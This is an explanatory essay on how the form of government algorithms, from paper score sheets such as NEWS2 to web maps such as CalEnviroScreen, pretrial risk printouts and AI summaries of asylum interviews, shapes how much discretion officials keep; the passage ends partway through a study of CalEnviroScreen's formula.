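# How the form of a government algorithm shapes officials' discretion

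## Discretion and the four forms of government algorithm

A government algorithm is a set of rules, on paper or in code, that a public body uses to turn facts about a case into a score, a category, a recommendation or an action. A clinic worker who adds up points on a printed sheet to see which patient needs a test is applying an algorithm, and so is a court clerk with a spreadsheet. *Algorithm Tips*, by Trielli, Stark and Diakopoulos, uses much the same definition for a database that helps journalists find such systems in US government. It defines an algorithm as a set of rules that turns data into a decision, a recommendation or a score, which includes weighted scorecards and flowcharts as well as programs.

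Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a particular case. A licensing officer has discretion if the law allows them to either grant or refuse an application. They have very little if the law requires them to grant every application that meets two listed conditions, though someone still has to judge whether the conditions are met.

Officials who deal with the public have discretion mostly because cases vary more than any legislature foresees. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made this argument in 1980 and called these officials street-level bureaucrats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) retells it with Dutch examples, such as an official deciding whether an applicant is employable or whether parents are really unwilling to pay towards a student's upkeep. Lipsky added that officials work under pressure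 and invent routines to cope, and that these routines add up to the policy the public experiences. A new score sheet, or anything else that changes the routines, therefore changes the policy.

An algorithm enters this work somewhere between the facts of a case and the final action. Its form determines how much an official still has to decide before that action is taken.

### A catalogue of 716 algorithms

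Lee, Sinchai and colleagues (2022), in *Cataloging Algorithmic Decision Making in the U.S. Government*, studied 716 entries that the Algorithm Tips database had published between June 2020 and December 2021. The entries come from regular searches of federal, state and local government websites for documents that point to an algorithm. Automated filters, experts and crowd workers then screen the results. The researchers read each entry's summary and linked document, and developed 87 codes to describe the algorithms' topics, technical sophistication and interfaces, meaning the form in which users encounter the rules.

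For 511 entries (71.4%), the researchers found a rule, such as a set of criteria, a formula, a flowchart or a matrix, but no sign of software. Another 187 (26.1%) involved software or some automated process. Only 18 (2.5%) involved machine learning, in which a program learns its rule from past data. The mix varied by field, with no sign of software in ten of the 11 entries on families, compared with five of the ten on taxation.

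Lee and colleagues sorted the entries into four groups by interface. Assessment instructions are documents, often PDFs, that a person has to decipher and follow. Web-based tools include dashboards, chatbots, online questionnaires and maps; all nine maps in the sample showed environmental risks, such as thunderstorms in Georgia or pollution in Californian communities. Automated alerts complete an assessment unprompted and start a process based on the result. The last group, software, includes models, mobile apps, proprietary programs and Excel workbooks.

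Government agencies can use several of these forms to address the same question. To judge an individual's risk from COVID-19, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued written guidance, Nebraska put a risk assessment online, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had an AI tool that predicted a patient's chance of dying.

The 71% may overstate the share of algorithms that don't use software, because an entry went into the lowest class if its document gave no indication of software. A published scoring formula may well describe what some program computes, and Lee and colleagues accept that certain systems are more complex than their descriptions. The pandemic also affected what the database contains, since 111 entries mention it and half of the 28 flowcharts deal with it. So did the database's purpose, which is to supply reporters with leads. In the first round, in 2016, Trielli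 and colleagues ran 61 search terms, collected 5,337 links and kept 159 federal algorithms that each passed at least one test of newsworthiness, such as whether misuse could do harm. Later rounds used different methods but were still meant for reporters.

The biggest gap, though, is that a catalogue counts algorithms rather than decisions. A flowchart that an office consults twice a year counts the same as a program that assesses a whole country's taxes. *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, a Danish doctoral thesis (Røhl, 2022), cites an estimate by Sweden's National Audit Office that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, 121 million of them fully automated. Those decisions came from 112 types of process. Paper rules may therefore be the most common kind of government algorithm and still account for a small share of government decisions.

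### One rule in four forms

Turning facts into an official act takes five steps. A person or a machine collects the facts, computes a result, interprets what the result means for the case, decides what to do, and carries out the decision. Suppose a county roads department has a rule to close the road if the river is forecast to rise above 3 metres. Three metres is the threshold, the value at which the outcome changes.

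Suppose first that the rule is a written assessment: a checklist, flowchart, table or score sheet that a person must read and work through. Here it is a laminated card in the duty office. The duty officer looks up the forecast and compares it with 3 metres. But the forecast is for a gauge two miles upstream and gives a range, from 2.8 to 3.3 metres, and the card does not cover either problem. The officer uses their own judgment on both, makes the decision, and sends out a crew with barriers.

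A web tool is an online calculator, dashboard or map that computes the result, but someone has to consult it. The county's map fetches the forecast and colours the road red when the figure passes 3. The officer no longer compares numbers and may never see the range behind the colour, but still has to judge what red means tonight and what to do.

An automated alert system sends a person a message when some condition holds. For example, a program might check the forecast every 15 minutes and text the duty officer when the forecast exceeds 3 metres. The officer still interprets the information, decides whether to send the crew, and sends them.

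Acting software carries out the decision itself, and no official takes part in the individual case. When the forecast is 3.1 metres, the program lowers a barrier and switches on the warning signs. Whoever wrote the program answered the questions about the gauge and the range in advance for all future floods, perhaps without realising it.

| Step | Written assessment | Web tool | Automated alert | Acting software |
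|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the facts | Person | Shared: a person opens the page and may type in figures | Software | Software |
| Compute | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Interpret | Person | Person | Person | No one, in the individual case |
| Decide | Person | Person | Person | Software |
| Carry out | Person | Person | Person | Software |

The web tool and the alert, which look nearly alike in the table, differ in who starts the process. If nobody opens the map, the road stays open without anyone having considered whether to close it. With the alert, the officer has to consider the question when the system sends a text message, and an officer who comes to rely on these messages may stop checking the river on quiet nights.

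### Performing a step and having a choice in it

The table records who performs each step, but whether that person may lawfully do anything else depends on the authority behind the rule. If a standing order obliges staff to close the road at 3 metres, the officer with the laminated card performs all five steps but has no discretion over the closure. If the card is only guidance, the same officer may keep the road open for another hour to let an ambulance through. A program's output can likewise be either binding or only guidance.

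A tool's form can be a poor guide to its authority. The catalogue's "software" group includes Excel workbooks for planning against climate hazards and for guardianship cases, as well as NeMO-Net, a NASA mobile game whose players help classify coral reefs. A spreadsheet that adds up a column makes no decision, so "acting software" here refers to a much narrower class of programs that complete the act themselves. "Automated alert" is also narrower here, and refers to a message that must reach a person, who may or may not act on it.

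An algorithm's form does affect officials' authority in one way. An official who carries out a step, even under a binding rule, can notice that a case is unusual and call a supervisor, or break the rule and answer for it. When the step is automatic, as with a barrier that lowers itself, nobody can do this until afterwards.

### From the street to the system

Bovens and Zouridis gave the best-known account of how an agency moves between these forms. In a street-level bureaucracy, computers store data while case managers decide cases with ample discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through templates and decision trees on a computer and have little discretion left. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and manage the system, answer questions from the public, or deal with objections.

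The main case is Dutch student grants. For decades, grant officers knew their students, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing, and guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could also pay for a degree.

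Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Printing from templates required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which in turn determined the facts the office had to collect. Automation therefore spread backwards through the process, from the decision letter to the application form. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision, which the officer could reject but in practice accepted by pressing a button. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided; an official assessed a case only if the student objected. From about 1996 students entered their own data, and the agency began to do without the typists.

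Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a Dutch patrol officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Afterwards, cameras recorded most offences and a central agency sent out fixed fines without human intervention. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a reduction, but the new law ruled that out.

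The Dutch cases cannot show how much of this the computers caused, because in both the legislature rewrote the law at about the same time. The 1986 Act specified the assessment in detail, and the 1990 reform moved minor traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, with fixed penalties for each level of speeding. Under that law, clerks working from a printed tariff would have had no more discretion than the software allowed. Software and detailed statutes advanced together, each making the other easier. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. They argue that discretion passes to the people who design the systems.

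### Degrees of automation

Three stages are rather few for all the arrangements that lie between a clerk with a pen and a camera that issues fines. Røhl distinguishes six types, according to how far the software's output determines the decision:

- Minimal automation: the official does nearly everything, with a word processor and perhaps some written standards.
- Acquisition and presentation of data: software gathers and displays material on the case.
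- Suggested procedural steps: software also proposes what to do next in handling the case.
- Supported decisions: software proposes a decision, or a short list of possible ones.
- Automated decisions: software decides under fixed, explicit rules.
- Autonomous decisions: software decides by patterns that it has learned from data, which nobody has written out and which may go on changing.

Two of Røhl's examples show how an official's task depends on whether software proposes a step or a decision. A Danish child-protection system leads social workers through the stages of an assessment but never suggests which intervention a child should get, so they have to decide that themselves. Systems for US disability benefits pick out cases that look like easy grants and propose the grant to an official, who reviews it and needs a reason to reject it.

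Røhl classifies a system by how people use it, whatever its designers intended, so the same program can belong to different types in different offices, or in the same office at different times. On this view, officials with heavy caseloads who approve every proposal unread are running automated decisions, even if the manual describes a support tool. Whether the law accepts these as human decisions is a separate question. Most agencies mix types. In a Swedish study of driving-licence permits that Røhl cites, staff handled 5% of cases manually and 41% with partial automation, while 54% went through automatically.

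The six types and the four forms draw different distinctions. Minimal automation, one of the six types, covers both an official with a blank sheet of paper and one with a detailed scoring form, although their positions are very different. The four forms do not distinguish a text message that reads "3.1 metres" from one that reads "close the road". Røhl also leaves out software that acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time, having found no example of it in the literature on administrative decisions.

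### What kind of program it is

None of this determines what kind of program produces the map, sends the text message or controls the barrier. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) propose five classes of system, distinguishing two classes only where the technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do.

People write the rules in hand-coded systems, such as Florida's platform for benefit eligibility. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. One such system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 with a regression model whose weights an auditor can read. Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, are hard even for experts to inspect. General-purpose systems, such as large language models,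 usually come from an outside supplier that has trained them broadly, and an agency adapts them to its own task. New York City did this with its MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps and act on their surroundings. Estonia is rebuilding its Bürokratt chatbot to be more agentic.

The class of algorithm matters most when officials interpret its output. A duty officer who doubts the red line on a hand-coded map can ask for the rule and learn that a forecast of 3.1 metres turned the line red. If a neural network coloured the line, the best available explanation is an approximation. If a language model wrote a paragraph of advice, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it.

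An algorithm's technical sophistication is also independent of its power to act. Lee and colleagues suggest that machine-learning systems may leave the human user out of the loop. The Dutch system for issuing fines also did this in the 1990s, using hand-coded rules and a camera.

Researchers often fail to report which class of algorithm they studied. Of 91 much-cited papers Rystrøm and colleagues examined, 50 (55%) gave too little detail to classify the system, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence supported. None was an empirical study of an agentic system. A finding about how officials respond to "AI advice" may therefore hold only for numerical risk scores.

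Some evidence does support putting form first. For *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2023) interviewed 43 policymakers and practitioners in and around Danish government. Most of the opportunities and risks they described concerned the degree of automation rather than any particular technique. But the journal received the manuscript in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, so the interviewees are very unlikely to have been thinking of systems that write fluent prose.

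### The British register

The best source on the current mix is the United Kingdom's public register of algorithmic tools. The government introduced a standard template for its records in 2021 and made reporting mandatory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies in 2025. By early 2026 it had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

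The register cannot be used to confirm or correct the American figures. Under the UK Government's policy, a tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions with public effect or deals directly with the public, and the policy defines a tool by its use of "complex algorithms". *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* adds that how a tool is used usually matters more than how complex it is. Even so, a printed flowchart is unlikely to be listed. Not every listed tool is in service, since the filters in *Algorithmic transparency records* range from "pre-deployment" to "retired".

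On 20 November 2026, the first fifty records listed in the UK Government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* included about a dozen for chatbots and other assistants that answer questions in writing or by telephone. Around ten were for tools that draft, summarise or transcribe text. There were also older kinds of web tools, including two mortgage calculators and a heat pump calculator, but these serve citizens, not officials. A few of the listed tools seem to be acting software for at least part of a task. One automatically creates cases in the data-protection regulator's case management system, and another uses fixed rules to calculate the fees each care provider in England must pay.

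A one-line description often doesn't show which form an algorithm takes. "Risk assessment of Universal Credit Advances for fraud prevention" might mean a score on a caseworker's screen, an alert, or a blocked payment. A reader has to open the full record to find out. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) notes in its entry on the standard that this record must cover the wider decision process and human oversight.

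The tools that write text fit the five steps least well. One summarises referrals for caseworkers who handle barring cases. Another suggests wording for inspection reports on children's homes, based on the evidence inspectors have gathered. Web tools and alerts leave interpretation to the official, but a summary does part of it beforehand by making some facts more prominent than others. Caseworkers still make the decision on a barring referral, and they can check the summary against the source documents it cites if they have time.

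## Written assessments: checklists, flowcharts and score sheets

A person using a written score sheet observes the facts, picks the box that fits them, adds up the points, reads off the result and acts on it. Hospital wards are a good place to study this process, because nurses fill in the same score sheet several times a day for each patient, and researchers have reviewed thousands of completed sheets.

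The best-known British score sheet is the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), which National Health Service staff use to spot patients who are deteriorating. Hospitals used to have their own charts, which measured different things and weighted them differently. The Royal College of Physicians (2017), a professional body for doctors, wanted one chart whose scores would mean the same thing everywhere. Acute hospital trusts have had to use NEWS2 since 2018.

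### Scoring a patient on NEWS2

The nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient is breathing extra oxygen. Each measurement falls into a band worth 0 to 3 points, and extra oxygen adds 2. Here is the sum for a feverish patient who is breathing fast but is fully alert:

| Measurement | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
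| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

No reading here is extreme enough to score 3, but a total of 7 is the threshold for an emergency. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse must immediately inform a specialist registrar (a senior trainee doctor) or someone more senior on the medical team. A team with critical care skills then makes an emergency assessment, while staff monitor the patient continuously and consider moving them to a high-dependency or intensive care unit.

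The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) recommends that if a score of 7 or more is new for the patient, staff should repeat the observations every 30 minutes at first, and a clinician should assess the patient within 30 minutes. For a new score of 5 or 6, both intervals are an hour, so a difference of one point can double the time a patient waits.

### Where judgement enters

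Points are easy to gain or lose at the first step. If the nurse counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result, a count of eleven gives 22 a minute, which scores 2. A count of ten gives 20, which scores 0 and lowers the patient's total to 5. Scoring consciousness takes more interpretation, because new confusion scores 3 and long-standing confusion scores nothing. The College advises asking relatives or staff whether the patient is more confused than usual, and assuming the confusion is new if nobody knows.

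Picking the box can also involve a medical decision. The chart has two scales for oxygen. The second is for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. These patients normally have lower oxygen levels. On that scale, 94% on room air scores 0, so the example patient's total drops to 6 points, below the threshold for the emergency response. A competent clinician is supposed to choose the scale and record the choice. In 2020 the Royal College of Physicians acknowledged that wards often used the second scale for patients with chronic lung disease who had no history of hypercapnic respiratory failure, and commonly did not record the decision.

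Nurses need no judgement to add up the points, but they do need it to act on the total. They have wide discretion to do more than the sheet requires and very little to do less. A nurse who is worried may call for help at any score, since clinical concern always overrides a low one. A nurse who thinks the score is too high has to refer the question to someone more senior, and the College wants any reason for not acting recorded in the notes. Doctors can also set a different threshold for a patient whose readings are always abnormal.

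In practice, nurses use more discretion than early warning scores formally give them. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* describes staff who were observed justifying inaction by saying the readings were usual for the patient. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, based on fieldwork in Denmark, found that haematology nurses paid extra attention to fever because infection is especially dangerous for their patients.

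Staff without that experience may rely on the number too much. HSIB, then England's investigator of hospital safety, found that an unchanged score sometimes falsely reassured staff who were new to acutely ill patients and were caring for people with COVID-19. This can happen because extra oxygen adds 2 points however much the patient needs, so someone who needs more and more of it to keep the same saturation can keep the same score. Staff write the flow rate on the chart, but it adds no points.

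### Mistakes on paper

Staff often get even the arithmetic wrong. Kolic, Crane and colleagues (2015), in *Factors affecting response to National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, followed 370 patients on an acute ward in London and found an incorrect score for 70 (18.9%). The clinical response was appropriate for 74.1% of patients, and it was worse at weekends and for patients with higher scores, who needed it most.

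The most detailed study of such errors comes from an Oxford surgical ward that used an earlier local score with five vital signs. In *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients. Of the complete sets, 16.9% contained a wrong weight or total. Readings in 1,554 sets should have triggered an alert, but in 515 of those (33.1%) staff did not record a score high enough to do so. Mistakes were especially common when a patient first became unstable. Staff mis-scored 3% of sets during a run of zero scores, but 55.3% of the first sets after such a run.

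Some of these mistakes may have reflected staff's judgement about the patient. When staff wrongly recorded an alert, the patient's next readings warranted one 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score below the alert level. When they wrongly recorded no alert, the next readings were below the alert level 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff could sense deterioration and recovery before these showed up in the score.

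At least part of this has a more ordinary explanation. The comparison groups patients one point below the alert level with patients who score zero, but those one point below are easier to mis-score as alerts and more likely to reach the alert level at their next assessment.

### The same score on a screen

Software that adds the points eliminates most arithmetic errors. In *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009), 26 nurses each scored ten written patient descriptions. They got 58% right with pen and paper and 96% with a handheld computer. Four weeks after the wards began using the computers, accuracy in a follow-up exercise there was 88%, and the average time per score had fallen from 37.9 seconds on paper to 24 seconds.

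Better scores haven't led to faster responses, though. In *Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay*, Wong, Knight and colleagues (2018) randomised the order in which 12 zones of an Oxford trauma unit switched from paper to handheld devices. Nurses recorded at least one score of 3 or more, the local threshold for urgent action, in 57% of electronic episodes (342 of 604) and 44% of paper ones (278 of 628). The patients were otherwise similar, so some high scores had probably gone unrecorded on paper. But nurses using the devices took the next set of observations no sooner, and patients stayed in hospital just as long.

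Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol*, found the same across four hospitals, but without randomisation. The score and the protocol were identical on paper and on screen, and the protocol required new observations within an hour of a high score. The median wait was 128 minutes on paper and 131 minutes on screen. Both were more than twice the permitted time, and miscounting evidently did not cause the delay. These Oxford hospitals used their own score rather than NEWS2, but the nurses' task was much the same.

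A nurse who adds up a patient's score on paper can raise the total slightly to get a doctor to the bedside, but would have to enter a false reading to do this if a tablet calculated the score. The Oxford software gave nurses a more honest option. They could record concern about a patient, and the protocol then required the same response as for a high score. Hospitals that replace paper without such an option may remove some useful judgement as well as mistakes.

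Screens can also hide a missing measurement, such as a temperature, that would leave a visible gap above the total on paper. MNSI, which investigates the safety of maternity care in England, describes such cases in *Incomplete observations generating incorrect EWS*. Electronic records produced a score from only some of the measurements without making this obvious to the user, and staff were sometimes late to seek help. Some hospital systems also send the score to a doctor, which makes them automated alerts.

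### Flowcharts for COVID-19 tests

A flowchart replaces the sum with a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published flowcharts for rapid COVID-19 antigen tests that first separated people with symptoms from people without, then branched on the test result. They generally called for a laboratory test to confirm a negative result in someone with symptoms or a positive result in someone without, because these results were the most likely to be wrong.

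A flowchart requires no addition, but a wrong answer early on does more damage than a wrong box on a score sheet. On the NEWS2 score sheet, a misjudged reading changes the total by three points at most, and the other readings still count. On a testing flowchart, if a tester decides that a mild headache isn't a symptom, the person goes down the other branch, where a negative result may end the process. Testers exercise discretion when they interpret the words in each box, and they have the most discretion at the top of the chart.

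### The Public Safety Assessment

In court, the official who makes the decision may do none of the scoring. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an American score sheet for the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the person before trial and on what conditions. It uses nine factors, including age, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court, but not race or gender. Weighted sums of the factors give two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of new criminal activity. The PSA also has a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime.

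These outputs are predictions, and a judge could draw various conclusions from them. A separate matrix, the Decision Making Framework, turns the predictions into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction agrees on its own matrix, considering its resources and how much risk it is willing to accept, so two counties can give different advice about people with identical scores.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system worked in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees looked up the nine factors in online records and calculated the scores. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age on which they were based. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or earlier offences.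 The judge usually chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

### What the advice changed in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran a randomised trial of the printout. Court employees calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. Because every case had a score, the researchers could also compare the PSA's advice with decisions the judge made without seeing it.

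*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, so most of the agreement did not come from reading the advice. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. Even with the printout, the judge chose a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases in which the framework recommended cash bail.

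The printout led the judge to follow more of the recommendations for cash bail but also more of those for signature bonds, and the overall rate of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. Imai and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk scores.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions became more accurate. A judge can err by granting a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither without it. Researchers can observe only the first kind of error, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

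Randomisation gets round the problem. Measured as shares of all the cases in a group, the total error rate equals:

(signature bond, behaved badly) + (would behave well on a signature bond) − (signature bond, behaved well)

The middle term is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups apart from chance, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it out. For example, the judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. Without the printout, 218 of those people missed a court date and 487 did not; with it, 221 did and 484 did not. The groups had 943 and 948 cases, so the error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

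Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from the printout. Following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. These are interim results from one county, and a judge with less information or experience might gain more from the advice.

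### Summaries written by language models

The Dane County judge could check the scores against the history supplied with them. A language model's summary is harder to check because it replaces a long prose document with a short one.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted two AI tools in 2024 and reported the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Officials with summaries reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The other tool searched and summarised policy notes on applicants' home countries, and saved 37 minutes a case.

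In the pilot, specialists checked every interview summary before officials saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found that a similar proportion of sampled decisions passed its quality review with and without the tool, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if officials also received the faulty summaries. If specialists kept checking every summary, their time would have to be subtracted from the 23 minutes saved. Officials also logged the timings themselves, and the pilot offices were chosen for their availability.

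Officials had mixed views of the summary. In a survey with 26 replies, 77% thought it helped them to understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Some 23% of users were not fully confident in its contents. None of those interviewed believed that a summary had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since people can't easily tell what they would have decided after reading something else.

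A summary leaves out much of what a transcript contains. Suppose an applicant says early in the interview that soldiers came to the house in March, and 30 pages later that they came after the harvest. The interpreter then asks for the question again, and it turns out that the first answer referred to a different visit. An official reading the transcript can see both the apparent contradiction and its explanation. A summary might give only "March", or report a contradiction without the exchange that resolved it. It also omits the wording of the questions, which may show that an answer was vague because the question was vague.

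*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, argues that the risk of misinterpretation is greater for people whose first language is not English. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing what is already there. An index would send the official back to the applicant's own words.

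The Home Office answers that the tool is only an aid. In *Asylum*, a written reply to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) repeated that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. Officials can open the transcript at any time, but they have to know there is something to look for. An official who conducted the interview may remember the exchange about the harvest, but a colleague who takes over the case has no reason to suspect it exists. Applicants could point out an omission, but according to SOAS's event page *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, nobody tells them when officials use the tools. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for comprehensive guidance for caseworkers before any future version is used.

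The designers left references to the transcript out of the interview summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. References would make it quicker to check the statements in a summary, but an official checking whether a summary had left anything out would still have to read the transcript.

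## Web tools: dashboards, maps and online calculators

Web tools prevent the addition errors that nurses make on paper, but only for officials who open them. Suppose a planning officer is considering a permit for a warehouse that will bring lorries past a school. A state website's air pollution map shows the area around the school in dark red. If no rule mentions the map, the officer may never look at it. An officer who does look might conclude that the area can't take more traffic, or that the red mostly reflects a refinery several miles away. Either way, the officer can lawfully grant or refuse the permit.

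This discretion shrinks once a legislature or an agency attaches a consequence to the display, even though the website looks the same. For example, a rule could reserve money for dark red areas or require the officer to write a report before granting a permit in one.

### How CalEnviroScreen scores a neighbourhood

CalEnviroScreen is an online map that ranks neighbourhoods in California by how much pollution they face and how vulnerable their residents are to it. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) launched it in 2013 and released the current version, 5.0, on 1 July 2026. It covers about 9,100 census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents each.

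The score combines 23 indicators in four groups. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report*, work through the calculation for a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno:

| Group | Indicators | Examples | Parlier's average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 8 | Ozone, pesticide use, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | 6 | Cleanup sites, impaired waters | 40.96 |
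| Sensitive populations | 4 | Asthma, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5 | Poverty, unemployment, housing burden | 81.27 |

Pounds of pesticide and asthma rates can't be meaningfully averaged, so the tool first converts each indicator to a percentile, the percentage of tracts with a lower value. Farms in the Parlier tract use about 3,050 pounds of pesticide per square mile, which puts the tract at the 95th percentile. A tract with no hazardous waste sites, for example, scores zero on that indicator and is left out of the ranking for it.

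The tool averages the percentiles within each group and then combines the groups in pairs:

Pollution burden = (exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2

Environmental effects get half weight because they show that pollutants are present, not that people are exposed to them. Parlier gets 56.70 for pollution burden and 84.91 for population characteristics. The tool divides each figure by the highest in the state (82.39 and 96.71) and multiplies by 10, which gives 6.88 and 8.78. The final score is their product, 60.41 out of a possible 100, which puts the tract in the top 5% statewide.

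OEHHA multiplies the two halves because poverty and poor health seem to make pollution more harmful. August and colleagues cite a study of postmenopausal women in which the association between long-term particulate pollution and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods.

They also list unsuitable uses for the tool. It can't show differences within a tract or trends over time, and officials shouldn't use it to assess the effects of a proposed project. The planning officer with the warehouse application could learn from the map that the area already has a heavy burden, but would need other evidence to judge what the lorries would add.

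### From a score to a legal designation

California sells greenhouse gas allowances to large polluters, and state law reserves at least 25% of the proceeds for "disadvantaged communities". The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), which includes OEHHA, decides which communities qualify. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) says the agency has "broad discretion" because the law names the kinds of criteria to use, such as public health and environmental hazards, but not how many communities to include. Since 2014, CalEPA has designated the tracts with the highest 25% of CalEnviroScreen scores. It chose that cutoff itself, as the law's 25% applies only to the money.

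CalEPA supports the cut-off with several measures of hardship. In California, 15.3% of adults aged 25 and over lack a high school diploma, 21% of households spend more than half their income on housing, 22% have experienced food insecurity, and 34.8% of residents are poor or nearly poor. These figures would support a cut-off of 15% or 35% about as well. CalEPA also cites continuity and the risk of spreading the money too thinly. Both reasons are reasonable, but they are policy judgements that no calculation on the map could have produced. The legislature exempted the designation from ordinary state rulemaking, although CalEPA must hold at least one public workshop.

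The final designation came in September 2026. According to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*, it covers:

- 2,259 tracts in the top 25% of overall scores
- 9 tracts in the top 5% for pollution burden, which have no overall score because their population data are missing or unreliable
- 436 tracts that overlap by at least a quarter with one designated in 2022
- land under the control of federally recognised tribes.

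That makes 2,704 designated tracts, nearly 30% of the state's total. The officials who award grants can still choose between projects, but they can't count a project in an undesignated tract towards the 25% minimum, even if they know the area is badly polluted. They may be able to fund it with other money, including money reserved under a separate minimum for low-income communities.

Small changes in the data can therefore matter a great deal for tracts near the cut-off. CalMatters (2026) reported that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25% in the draft of version 5.0 but not in the final version. State officials attributed the changes in scores to newer data and corrections. Community groups objected that conditions in the neighbourhoods had not improved, but a tract can drop in the ranking without improving if other tracts move up.

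Other funders apply different rules to the same ranking. A Bay Area Air District grant programme gave preference to projects serving environmental justice communities, including those in the top 30% of the ranking. A tract at the 72nd percentile could benefit from that preference even though it missed CalEPA's 25% cut-off. The district's staff had more discretion than a fixed cut-off would allow, since they could weigh the preference against a project's other merits.

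### How much depends on the formula

OEHHA had to make choices in the formula that other competent analysts might have made differently. Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) tested how much these choices matter in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*. They rebuilt version 4.0 from its documentation, checked that their copy reproduced every designation, and then made three changes. They replaced percentiles with standardised scores, which preserve how far a tract is from the average. They also averaged the two halves of the score instead of multiplying them, and added survey data on conditions such as cancer and kidney disease.

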